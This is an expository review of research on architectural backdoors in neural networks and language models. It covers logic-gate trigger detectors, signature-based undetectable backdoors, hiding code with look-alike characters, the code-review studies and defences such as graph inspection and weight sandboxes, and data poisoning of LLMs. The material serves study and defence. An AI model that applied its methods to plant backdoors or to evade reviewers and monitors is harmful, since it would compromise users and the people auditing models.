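The network first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, which doesn't change the probabilities. If three classes have logits of 4, 1 and −2, they become 0, −3 and −6. When the detector fires, the network raises the logit of the attacker's class by the absolute value of the lowest logit plus 1, which is 7 here. If the attacker wants the third class, its logit rises from −6 to 1 and exceeds the others, which are all zero or below. This works for any logits, and therefore for any weights.

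The attacker chooses an output position, though, and someone who publishes an architecture for strangers to train may not know whether output three will mean "frog" or the name of an employee. A targeted attack therefore makes most sense when the attacker knows the user's task or when everyone uses the same standard list of classes.

### What the proof assumes

The backdoor works only if the altered part stays in the network. Someone who rewrites the model from its published description, or copies only the layers before the multiplication, avoids it. People often replace the last layer when fine-tuning for a new task, but this does not remove the backdoor if the zeros come before that layer. The new layer receives the same zeros for every triggered image, so it can only give the same answer to all of them. Replacing the layer would, however, stop a targeted attack on the old logits.

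The detector also needs an input that the attacker can interpret without knowing the network's weights, which Langford and colleagues call a "semantically meaningful representation". The raw image qualifies, and so does the output of an earlier network whose weights stay frozen. The intermediate features of a newly trained network usually don't, because they differ between training runs.

The model's own output can also qualify, because the training labels determine what each position in it means. One of the backdoors in the paper reads the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and responds to pictures that have something in common with the first three classes.

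A trainable layer in front of the detector breaks this assumption, because the attacker can't predict how the layer will change the trigger. The attacker also has to know how users prepare their images. Many rescale pixel values before the image reaches the model, for example by subtracting the dataset's average brightness, so a pixel that should have been exactly 1 might arrive as 2.1.

### Twelve types of architectural backdoor

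Langford and colleagues sort these backdoors by how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network, and whether the attack is targeted. There are 12 types, because they distinguish two detection methods, three signal paths and two kinds of attack (targeted or untargeted).

A constant-based detector stores the trigger, or some other fixed numbers, in the computation graph and compares the input with them. An operator-based detector stores no such numbers. It relies on operations such as pooling, and can produce the constants it needs while it runs. For example, subtracting an input from itself gives 0, the sigmoid (a common activation function) turns 0 into one half, and adding two halves gives 1. The detector can then build the whole trigger from these zeros and ones, without the pattern ever being stored in the file.

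A separate path carries the signal around the network's own layers. The checkerboard backdoor of 2022 worked this way, with a direct connection from the image.

On a shared path, the network's own layers carry the signal. For example, the backdoor could blank out the image when it detects the trigger, so that the rest of the network classifies an empty picture. A targeted version would have to substitute something that the network recognises as the chosen class, such as a picture of a frog. This only works if the network has learned to recognise frogs, so unlike multiplying by zero, it is not guaranteed to work for all weights.

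An interleaved path goes in and out of the network's layers and needs more than one detector. The first detector might respond to the trigger in the image by setting some features to an extreme value. Ordinary layers would then process these features, and a second detector would look for the extreme value and change the output. Splitting the backdoor between detectors makes this type difficult to build and potentially very hard to detect.

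### Accuracy, speed and size

The researchers built all 12 types into ResNet18 and trained the resulting models on CIFAR-10. Each type succeeded on 100% of triggered images and had no effect on task accuracy. To check that the backdoors did not disturb training, the researchers also trained models with and without them from the same random starting point. The final weights were bit-for-bit identical.

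The backdoors differed in how much they slowed the model down and how many lines of code they added.

| Path and goal | Operators: slowdown | Operators: lines | Constants: slowdown | Constants: lines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared, targeted | 11,380% | over 100 | 4.5% | over 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% | 6 | 4.4% | 8 |
| Separate, targeted | 6.0% | 7 | 4.6% | 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | 5.4% | 6 | 4.3% | 9 |
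| Interleaved, targeted | 7.7% | 20 | 6.2% | 16 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 8.0% | 22 | 6.4% | 15 |

The paper gives a median slowdown of 5.4% and a median of 9 added lines, each the sixth-lowest of 12 values. The usual median, the average of the sixth and seventh values, is 5.7% for the slowdown and 12 for the added lines. The line counts are for the shortest version of each backdoor the researchers could write, while the slowdowns come from their own implementation.

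A 5% slowdown would be hard to notice without a clean copy of the model for comparison. The slowest type would be obvious because it makes the model take about 115 times as long. It has to transform the data into a stand-in for the target class using operations alone, which takes an exceptional amount of memory. The constant-based version stores the stand-in instead.

The 2024 paper repeated the 2022 paper's comparison on AlexNet, again choosing the best of 50 trained models. The network with an untargeted backdoor on a shared path had a task accuracy of 81.4%, the same as the clean network, compared with 80.2% for the network with the original checkerboard layer. Both backdoored networks fell to 10.0% when the trigger was present.

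All these experiments used the checkerboard trigger for compatibility with the earlier work. The claim that the method works for any pattern is therefore supported only by the logic of NAND gates, which is sound. The experiments also don't show how large and slow a detector for a complicated trigger would be. They used small photographs in ten classes, although the persistence proof doesn't depend on image size or the number of classes.

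### Detectors that leak a little

Langford and colleagues also tested imperfect detectors, which give a weak signal on clean images. They trained ResNet18 for ten epochs with detectors whose average error was 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Even at 0.1, task accuracy was less than two percentage points below normal. The networks ended up with different weights because training had adapted to that signal, but a user could see this only by comparing them with a clean network trained from the same starting point.

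As with the 2022 layer, the leak matters more if the attacker adds the backdoor after training. With a perfect detector, the altered network treats clean inputs exactly as the original did, so the old weights still work. An attacker could take a popular model that someone else has trained, insert the backdoor and republish it without any training data or changes to the weights.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy and loaded its weights into altered copies. With perfect detectors, accuracy did not change. They then tried three types of backdoor with each of the three levels of error. Eight of the nine combinations scored between 92.96% and 93.06%. The other, a targeted backdoor on a shared path with an error of 0.1, scored 90.76%, a loss of 2.2 points.

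### A trigger that only the attacker can make

Anyone who finds a detector made of logic gates can work out the trigger from it and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, had already designed a backdoor without this weakness. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model and sells applicants tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

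The design uses a digital signature, which involves two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The backdoored model contains the public key and a component that runs alongside the original classifier $h$. It treats part of the input as a message $m$, one bit $y$ as the answer the attacker wants, and another part $\sigma$ as a possible signature:

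$$\tilde h(m,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(m,y)\\ h(m,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attacker can trigger the backdoor with almost any input by overwriting the small part that holds $y$ and $\sigma$. Each message needs its own signature, so the trigger changes every time, and seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

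The word "undetectable" in the title covers two separate results. The signature backdoor works with any classifier. If secure signatures exist, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from the original just by submitting inputs and checking the outputs. Even someone who can read the whole model can't find an input on which the two versions differ, but they may well notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

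Their stronger result does hold against someone who can read every weight, but it covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer of random features, using either cosines or ReLU. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers in the hidden layer. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the tampered numbers from untampered ones. These are weight backdoors, and a user can remove them by generating new random numbers and retraining the network.

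In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended this kind of result to deep networks, with a guarantee that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. The result requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that strongly compresses them, and later layers that don't stretch or shrink distances too much. The backdoor is again in the random numbers of the first layer. Unusually, it lets the attacker change any input a great deal and still get almost the same output, which could help a harmful input pass for a harmless one.

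So neither proof of undetectability against a full inspection applies to a trigger detector placed in the architecture.

Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can resist fine-tuning. In most natural versions of the signature checker, the component gives the same negative result for every input without a valid signature, so training has no reason to adjust its weights. They then proved a more general result with three copies of a network that vote on the answer. Changing any single weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and training leaves the whole network as it was. (A user who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably wonder why it never improved.)

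This protection ends when the user replaces the weights with random values, because the checker that Goldwasser and colleagues describe for neural networks is made of weights. But checking a signature is a function of zeros and ones, so NAND gates without weights could in principle do it. Such a backdoor would survive retraining from scratch, and its trigger would remain secret even from someone who had the entire model. Neither group built one. It would probably take many thousands of gates, whereas most of the 12 types add only a handful of lines, so it would be harder to hide in a computation graph.

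## 2024: whether people and tools can find the altered layer

Because training can't remove these backdoors, a user has to notice the extra operations in the code or the computation graph. These operations often take up only a few lines of code.

### People reading the code

To test whether people would notice such lines, Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral students. They wrote six more backdoors that were meant to be hard to spot, each in a different well-known image model. The participants read the code in PyCharm, an ordinary programming editor.

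In the first part, the participants didn't know that any model might have a backdoor. They looked at two models for a minute each, chose the one they preferred and explained why. Each participant did this five times. One of the two models had a backdoor in 36 of the 55 comparisons, and participants preferred that model in 12 of those 36 (33%).

This percentage is hard to interpret because the two models in a pair always had different architectures. The backdoored MobileNetV2 received no votes to the other model's seven, but a clean MobileNetV3 also received none to a clean vision transformer's ten. Comparing the same model with and without the backdoor would have been more informative. The participants' reasons are more useful. They based only five of the 36 choices on suspicion of the code and eight on coding style. In one of the five, the participant distrusted the clean model and chose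 the backdoored one. One participant preferred a network because it didn't use ReLU6, a common activation function.

In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor is, warned that the models might contain one, and gave participants two minutes with each model.

| Backdoored model | Viewings | Backdoor found | Harmless part suspected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
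| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the rows | 30 | 11 | 17 |

The paper reports a detection rate of 37%, which matches 11 out of 30, although it prints the total as 10. It also says that participants suspected harmless parts of the backdoored models in 19 cases (63%), but the table's rows add up to 17 (57%). Participants also suspected something in 10 of 25 viewings of clean models. They had little confidence in about half of their correct answers.

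Detection rates differed widely between models. Participants found the backdoors in EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt in 8 of 11 viewings, but those in the other four models in only 3 of 19. The backdoor in the Swin Transformer used Cyrillic and Coptic characters that look like the letter x. Python treats these as different variables, though the code seemed to update a single x line after line. Only one viewer in six found this backdoor, even though PyCharm highlighted the characters and displayed a warning.

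The most common false alarm was a routine block of code that downloads trained weights from a link. The concern was reasonable, since those weights could contain a backdoor. The second most common false alarm was a few lines that rescale the image using hard-coded numbers.

Langford and colleagues call these results anecdotal. The sample was small, and the participants talked to an interviewer while they worked, which may have influenced them. Students with two minutes are also a poor stand-in for a security reviewer with a whole afternoon. On the other hand, the researchers had told them what to look for, and most people who download a model have had no such warning. (Childress and colleagues later cited the study as showing that 37% of "professional reviewers" noticed the backdoor. The figure is a share of viewings, and ten of the 11 participants were students.)

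Practice might help people find the altered layer. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2025) describes a website where people can plant backdoors in a network's architecture, activate them and try out a defence.

### Language models as reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the same six backdoored models to two free chatbots, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard. They first asked whether anything looked suspicious, then whether the chatbot could identify a backdoor. In a third prompt, they defined architectural backdoors and gave an example before asking about the model.

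Bard identified the backdoor in 8 of 18 answers and gave a useful hint in another six. The longer explanation didn't help. Bard found three of the six backdoors with each short prompt and two with the long one, which it twice refused to answer. GPT-3.5 found one backdoor according to the paper's table and none according to its text. When asked only whether anything looked suspicious, it listed between five and ten harmless components for every model.

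According to the paper's abstract, language models outperform humans at this task. This claim is based only on Bard's result, and 44% against 37% is a small difference with so few cases.

These chatbots are now outdated, and current models are far better at auditing ordinary code. But no one appears to have published a comparable test of how well models from 2025 or 2026 detect architectural backdoors.

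The nearest result concerns another kind of malicious model code. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) disguised an attack as part of a language model's architecture. While the victim fine-tunes the model, the code searches the training data for passwords and similar secrets and makes the model memorise them, so the attacker can later extract them by querying the model. Gemini 3 Pro audited the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol ten times, and every audit missed the attack. Automated code analysis also raised no alert.

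So a capable model can miss malicious code carefully disguised as architecture, but it may not miss six extra lines in ResNet18. The secret-stealing code interferes with training and leaves its results in the weights, so a reviewer has to look for something different. A reviewer of ResNet18 can also compare the file with many public copies of the network.

### Inspecting the code and the graph

As a simple defence, Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed rejecting any architecture that connects the input to the output in the way their backdoor needs. The rule has to forbid any fixed path that carries the image around the early trainable layers, because a rule against only paths with no trainable layers at all would miss their own checkerboard layer. This broader rule catches the checkerboard and other backdoors that read the image and use a separate path.

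The rule doesn't catch the GoogLeNet backdoor that reads the model's output and changes the score of the fourth class, because every route from the image to that backdoor runs through the trained network. It also misses a backdoor that blanks out the image before the first layer, since this has the same structure as ordinary preprocessing, in which fixed operations prepare the image for the first trainable layer.

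Looking at the compiled computation graph is often easier than reading code. The graph contains only operations and their connections, so the trick with Cyrillic letters no longer works, and a separate path shows up as an extra branch. Langford and colleagues recommend checking the graph after the compiler has optimised it, since an earlier version may differ from what runs. One common viewer, torchviz, shows only components with parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. PyTorch's own list of a model's modules omits the logic gates in the paper's small example for a similar reason.

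Large clean graphs also look strange, which makes a backdoor harder to spot. Langford and colleagues point to YOLOv5, a popular object detector, and say part of its graph looks much like a backdoor. An attacker can also use existing tools to scramble a graph.

Software can compare the graph with a trusted reference, as Childress and colleagues recommend. This works well for catching operations that someone added during conversion, but it doesn't help if the reference came from the attacker. If the reference is another version of the same network, the comparison will show many harmless differences.

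Bober-Irizar and colleagues also suggested interval analysis, which passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value and calculates the range that each component can produce. The range of a trainable layer depends on its weights, while that of a fixed detector is always the same. For the checkerboard detector, with pixels between −1 and 1, the calculation is

$$x\in[-1,1]\;\Rightarrow\;(e^{x}-1)^{10}\in[0,\,224]\;\Rightarrow\;A\in[0,\,50{,}000]\quad\text{(approximately)}.$$

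The true maximum of $A$ is about 12,400, because no window can be entirely white and entirely black at once, but either number is far larger than the normal values in such a network. A detector made of logic gates is much less conspicuous. Its output always lies between 0 and 1, but so does a sigmoid's, and ReLU6's output always lies between 0 and 6. A tool that flagged every component with constant bounds would also flag sigmoid and ReLU6. Neither version of the 2022 paper reports testing the idea.

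Formal verification is more ambitious. As Childress and colleagues explain, a solver tries to prove that no input very close to a given clean one activates a hidden branch. If the proof fails, the solver returns an input that does activate it, which may expose the trigger. Such solvers don't yet scale to large models. The usual guarantee also covers only tiny changes to each pixel, so a solver could correctly certify a picture as safe even though adding a small black-and-white checkerboard to its corner would activate the backdoor.

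Another approach is to restrict which operations an architecture may contain. Blocking known logic gates won't work, because too many formulas can act as one. Langford and colleagues prefer a ban on long chains of operations without weights. An attacker needs operations without weights, since a trainable layer in the middle of a detector would make its result unpredictable. But the limit would have to be strict, because their pooling detector for a checkerboard is only a few operations long. A strict limit would also block harmless components such as Mish, an activation function made of several simpler ones, which users would have to list as exceptions. Langford's group didn't measure how many clean models the ban would reject. They also advise against hypernetworks, which generate the weights of other networks and make a backdoor very hard to locate.

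When the attacker doesn't know the weights, a detector can read only the raw input, the final output and the features from any frozen layers. The most promising inspection method, which Langford and colleagues suggest, is to follow these through the code and check that nothing alters them before they reach a trainable layer. In a typical network only a few blocks handle such data, so the reviewer can skip most of the file. This check also covers the backdoor in GoogLeNet if the reviewer examines everything done to the output.

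But the shortcut is safe only if the user retrains the model from scratch. An attacker who supplies trained weights knows what every internal feature means and can put a detector anywhere in the network. Fine-tuning might change those features enough to break the detector, but a user who runs the model as delivered would have to inspect the whole network.

Software can do some of this tracing. The batch isolation checker from *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) does it only to verify that one user's data can't affect another's results. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for models that process both images and text. The audit examines the model's code and how the model's internal states change from layer to layer.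 The paper's backdoor adds nothing to those states unless the trigger is present, so checking them for the backdoor would need an input that contains the trigger.

### The weight sandbox

A user can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Langford and colleagues put one trainable layer in front of the suspect model and another behind it, and call the result a weight sandbox. If $f^*$ is the suspect model, the user trains

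$$g(x)=V\,f^*(Px+q)+c.$$

The front layer is a 1×1 convolution that multiplies each pixel's three colour values by the matrix $P$ and adds $q$. The rear layer mixes the model's outputs using $V$ and $c$. All four are learned during training, so the attacker can't know them in advance.

The detector now receives altered colours. A logic gate designed for inputs of exactly 0 or 1 may get 0.2 and 0.7 instead. Even a small change can stop a sharpened detector from changing the predicted class, because the detector needs an almost exact score to do so.

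The rear layer protects against different attacks. It can rearrange the outputs during training, so output three of the inner model may no longer mean "frog". This interferes with targeted attacks and with detectors that read the output. Like any new last layer, it can't help once the detector has multiplied the outputs by zero.

Langford and colleagues tried the sandbox on their own backdoors but gave no figures for the results. They write in one passage that the sandbox "effectively disrupts" the backdoors and preserves accuracy, but in another that it partially disables them, with a minor loss of performance. Readers therefore can't tell which backdoors still worked, or how often.

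They also note that the backdoor remains in the model and only the way to trigger it is now unknown. The front layer treats every pixel alike, so two pixels of the same colour still match afterwards. An attacker who expected the sandbox might therefore get around it with a detector that responds to an arrangement of matching and differing pixels, whatever their colours. Wider filters, which blend neighbouring pixels, would make this harder.

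An attacker who obtained the trained sandbox's $P$ and $q$, just 12 numbers in total, could calculate which colours the front layer would turn into the original trigger, unless $P$ happens to be non-invertible. Some of those colours might not be valid pixel values, but the user should still keep these weights secret. If the front layer starts out passing images through unchanged, training on clean data may barely change it, and the original trigger might still work. The paper reports no test against an attacker who has planned for the sandbox.

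### Defences designed for weight backdoors

Most older defences look for traces of a backdoor in the weights or the training data. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that are rarely active on clean images, assuming that some of them respond only to the trigger, and then fine-tunes the rest. It leaves a pooling operation or a logic gate in place because neither is a neuron with weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that architectural backdoors survive fine-pruning.

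Data cleaning fails because it searches the training set for poisoned examples, often by looking for images that produce unusual activity inside the network. With a backdoored architecture, the training set may be clean, and the backdoor's trigger detector does nothing unusual on clean images.

Trigger reconstruction comes closer, since it relies on the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse starts with a rough guess at the trigger and improves it by following the slope of the model's output. A detector made of exact logic gates has no useful slope, because the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero. A guess with all but one pixel right therefore gives the same result as a random one.

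A defender could instead try patterns blindly. There are only 512 ways to fill a 3 by 3 pixel square with black and white, so a defender who knew the trigger's size and position could test them all. There are about 34 million ways for a 5 by 5 square and about $1.8\times10^{19}$ for an 8 by 8 square.

Defences that clean up the input are more promising, because they don't depend on where the backdoor is. Bober-Irizar and colleagues expect two of them, Februus and SentiNet, to defeat the checkerboard attack. Both look for a small region of the image with too much influence on the answer, so a trigger spread over the whole image would avoid them. The later backdoors that multiply the output by zero may also avoid them, even when the trigger is a small patch. SentiNet finds influential regions by measuring how the output responds to changes in the network's features, and once the detector has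 fired, the output no longer responds to those features. A blank influence map would be suspicious, but it wouldn't show where the trigger is.

When a defender discovers the trigger for a weight backdoor, the usual remedy is to train the model on triggered images with the correct labels until it unlearns the association. This doesn't work on a backdoor that multiplies the output by zero, so the defender has to delete the added operations from the architecture. If the trigger detector was exact, removing it doesn't change the model's answers on clean images, so the repaired model needs no further training. Childress and colleagues advise testing the trigger again afterwards and continuing to remove suspicious branches until it has no effect, though this won't reveal a second backdoor with a different trigger.

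## 2024: why language models looked different, and the first attempt on them

By early 2024, the groups around Bober-Irizar and Langford had built architectural backdoors only in small image classifiers. Many more people were using language models, but hardly anyone had tried to backdoor one by changing its operations.

### The state of knowledge in early 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., April 2024) surveyed the unsolved problems in making large language models (LLMs) safe. Its chapter on poisoning and backdoors is mostly about training data that an attacker has tampered with. The chapter doesn't mention architectural backdoors, so it doesn't claim that none existed for language models. Its closest statement is that handcrafted backdoors, which an attacker with full access writes directly into a model, "have not yet been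 demonstrated on LLMs".

They cite two groups for handcrafted backdoors. Hong and colleagues edited weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also described a signature checker that runs alongside the original model, so the statement covers, probably unintentionally, one design that changes the architecture.

In September 2024, Miah and Bi wrote in *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* that an architectural backdoor existed for vision models but that nobody had developed one for large language models. They called their own attack the first of its kind in natural language processing. That claim needs some qualification because two earlier attacks were similar.

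One of them replaces the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens and looks up their numbers. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*, wanted a backdoor that required no training. They rejected direct weight editing because finding the right changes among so many weights would take too much computation. Their altered tokenizer gives certain words the numbers of other words, so a model might receive "good" as "bad", while its architecture and weights stay the same. This attack would probably not survive retraining from scratch, because a model trained only on the swapped numbers would learn what they mean.

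The other attack, *ImpNet*, is a closer precedent. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered a compiler, the program that turns a finished model into machine code, so that it added a trigger detector and a switch to the model. They tested it on BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. In their example, the model decides whether a text contains harmful content. When the trigger was present, the compiled model gave the attacker's chosen answer every time, and its accuracy on clean text did not change.

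The trigger in ImpNet is a token repeated at certain positions in a text and absent from the positions in between. One version uses seven occurrences of "and" at particular distances. With distances from one to nine tokens, there are $9^7$, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern and did not find it. A defender who knew the scheme could still try all 4.8 million, so the number of patterns gives a text trigger only modest protection. Another version uses blank braille characters, which look like spaces on the page but reach the model as unknown tokens.

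Whether ImpNet is an architectural backdoor depends partly on the definition. Clifford and colleagues say it isn't, because the model's own code stays clean and the extra operations appear only in the compiled version. Childress and colleagues count backdoors inserted by a compiler as architectural. Either way, ImpNet had already shown in 2022 that fixed operations could control a language model's answer whatever its weights were, though the answer in that experiment was a single label rather than generated text.

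### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these papers explains why research on language models lagged behind. The most obvious guess is that triggers are harder to detect in text, but the opposite is true. A pixel can be slightly too grey for a detector, whereas a token number either matches or doesn't. Briglia and colleagues, in their 2026 attack on models that process images and text, use a detector that shows this clearly:

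$$T(x)=\max_i\ \sigma\bigl(100\,(0.5-|z_i-\tau|)\bigr)$$

Here $z_i$ is the number of the token at position $i$, $\tau$ is the number of the trigger token, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns large positive inputs into almost 1 and large negative ones into almost 0. Token numbers are whole numbers, so $z_i$ and $\tau$ are either equal or differ by at least 1. The sigmoid's input is therefore either 50 or at most −50, and its output is within about $2\times10^{-22}$ of 1 or 0. To recognise a phrase instead of a single token, a detector needs a check for each token and a few logic gates to combine the results.

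An attacker can't predict the contents of a retrained embedding table, so the detector has to read the token numbers before the table converts them. This requires an extra connection that a reviewer could look for. The numbers also depend on the tokenizer. If a user trains from scratch with a new vocabulary, the number that used to mean "Mike" may now mean "parsley". ImpNet's repetition pattern avoids the tokenizer problem because it works with any token.

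Representing text as whole numbers also has a disadvantage for attackers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), a theoretical paper, describes a backdoor for ordinary networks whose trigger sits in the least significant bits of the input. This doesn't work for text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the paper instead assumes that the attacker has some way to hide a signal in the wording. In practice, attackers can change text invisibly, for example with ImpNet's blank braille characters or the Cyrillic "o" that Briglia and colleagues substitute for the Latin one. So the difficulty of recognising a trigger can't be what held people back.

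A better explanation is that few users retrain language models from scratch, so an architectural backdoor's main advantage, its ability to survive such retraining, would rarely matter. An image classifier for small photographs takes little computing to train, and Bober-Irizar's group trained 50 for each attack. The smallest LLaMA-2 model, with 7 billion weights, took 184,320 hours of processor time. Anwar and colleagues put the cost at about $300,000, and at more than $2.5 million for the largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion weights. Briglia and colleagues write that developers rarely train the kind of model they study from scratch, and Miah and Bi assume that most users download a trained model.

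These costs affect researchers too, and Anwar and colleagues name them as a key obstacle to studying poisoned training data in large models. They presumably also discourage tests of whether an architectural backdoor survives the full training of such a model, although none of the papers makes this connection.

Fine-tuning alone may not remove an ordinary backdoor from a model's weights. Anwar and colleagues describe experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, published in 2024, in which standard safety training did little to remove backdoors from language models in most cases. The backdoors were more persistent in larger models. An attacker whose victims will only fine-tune the model therefore has less reason to change its architecture.

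Poisoned data was already a practical way to put backdoors in language models, because developers collect much of the training text from the open internet, where anyone can publish. By April 2024, researchers had shown that poisoning works in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. They had not yet shown that it works in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of general text.

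Later studies showed it for pretraining as well. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind up to that year, pretraining models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the dataset, rather than a certain percentage of the text, as earlier work had assumed. Between their smallest and largest datasets, the necessary share of poisoned text would fall by a factor of about 43.

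This result came too late to influence anyone's choices in 2022 or 2023, but it strengthens the explanation. It also weakens the case for retraining as a remedy, because text collected again from the same websites may contain the same poisoned documents. An architectural backdoor would still have an advantage against a user who filters the training text well.

Language models may also leave less room for altered code. Image classifiers circulate in many slightly different versions, and Langford and colleagues note that users seldom verify them. Many people load language models through one library, Hugging Face's Transformers, so an attacker might find fewer unofficial copies to hide among. None of the papers gives this reason for the gap, and it is probably a weak one. Some widely used models from large companies run only if the user accepts the provider's code, and Briglia and colleagues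 point out that users have little basis to distinguish such code from a malicious version.

### What a fixed component can do to generated text

The two kinds of model differ mainly in their output. An image classifier gives one answer, while a language model generates hundreds of tokens in a row, each depending on those before it.

The persistence argument from Langford's group isn't specific to images. It requires an input that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, and a component that training can't alter or bypass. A language model's token numbers meet the first condition, and its logits are a convenient place for the component to act. The attacker even has an advantage over someone who targets an image classifier, because output 3,000 of a language model stands for token 3,000 of its vocabulary whatever the user trains it on, as long as the user keeps the tokenizer.

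If the component multiplies all the logits by zero, as in the 2024 design, each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary gets the same probability:

$$p_i=\frac{e^0}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}e^0}=\frac{1}{V}$$

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token then has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Software that draws the next token at random will produce a jumble of word fragments from many languages. The chance that ten draws form a particular ten-token sentence is 1 in $10^{50}$. Software that always takes the highest-scoring token will probably print the same one repeatedly, because all tokens are tied. Either way, the service would be useless while the trigger was present. Langford and colleagues mention denial of service as a possible aim of architectural backdoors. An attacker could achieve this in a language model of any size, but could not control what the model writes.

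The targeted version from 2024 raises one chosen logit above all the others, which also works in a language model. This would be enough wherever a single token matters, such as when a company uses a language model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a message is harmful. In longer text, the same operation would produce the chosen word at every step. To produce a whole sentence, the component would have to store that sentence and track how much of it the model had already written. Fixed operations can do this in principle, and the result would survive any training, but the sentence would be the same whatever the user had asked.

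Most attackers would probably prefer a reply that fits the conversation, such as a recommendation for a certain product or a subtle mistake in a piece of code. Only the model's learned abilities can produce such a reply, so the component has to push the model's internal features in some direction and leave the later layers to generate the text. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, which used this method on language models in 2025, describes the result as "not entirely controllable". The features also differ between training runs, so a direction calculated for the old weights would probably no longer correspond to anything in particular after retraining from scratch. An attacker therefore has to choose between a fixed output that survives all training and one that fits the conversation but depends on the weights.

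Text generation adds another complication. After the model has processed the user's message, software with a key-value cache normally passes it only the newest token at each step. A detector that checks only the current input would recognise the trigger in the message but miss it at later steps. The attack on batches therefore places its detector in the cache, so that it stays active while the model generates text.

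These points suggest that disrupting a language model through its architecture was always feasible, but that making it write what an attacker wanted was harder. Miah and Bi attempted disruption.

### Miah and Bi's noise module

Their backdoor is a small module with two parts. The first compares the tokens of the input with one or more trigger words. The second adds random numbers to the features inside the model:

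$$h' = h + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)$$

Here $h$ stands for the model's features and $\varepsilon$ for noise drawn from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the trigger, $\sigma$ is close to 1. With the trigger, it is above 30, and the noise drowns out whatever the model has worked out about the text. (The abstract describes the module as changing the weights, but according to this formula it changes only the features.)

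Miah and Bi built the module into three models that classify text. They downloaded two of them, BERT (109 million weights) and a smaller version called DistilBERT (66 million), with their trained weights and fine-tuned them. In both, the module sits after the last layer. The third is a small transformer with 0.5 million weights that they trained from scratch.

The tests used five classification tasks. Emotion consists of short messages that each express one of six feelings, AG News sorts news stories into four subjects, and Twitter Financial News has 20 topics. In SST-2 and IMDB, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative. The trigger words were "Mike", "Subsequently" and "are". A detector for "are" alone would fire on much ordinary English, so the single-word tests presumably used "Mike" or "Subsequently".

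The results for BERT with one trigger word are as follows.

| Dataset | Random guessing | Task accuracy, no backdoor | Task accuracy, backdoor | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotion | 16.7% | 92.7% | 92.6% | 23.6% |
| AG News | 25.0% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 34.1% |
| Financial News | 5.0% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 9.3% |
| SST-2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 94.0% | 54.4% |
| IMDB | 50.0% | 90.7% | 90.9% | 60.9% |

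The module has little effect on normal use, and the trigger lowers accuracy to somewhat above chance. The damage looks greatest on Financial News because a random guess among 20 topics is nearly always wrong. With two classes, a guess is right half the time, which Miah and Bi acknowledge as a limitation. DistilBERT gave similar results, and so did triggers of two or three words.

Since accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model is guessing, they also ran it several times on each text and measured how much its answers varied. Their measure is the Shannon entropy,

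$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of runs in which the model gave answer $i$. If the answer is always the same, the entropy is 0. If the model divides its answers evenly among four classes, it is 2. On AG News, which has four classes, the average for BERT was 1.91 with the trigger, so its answers were close to random.

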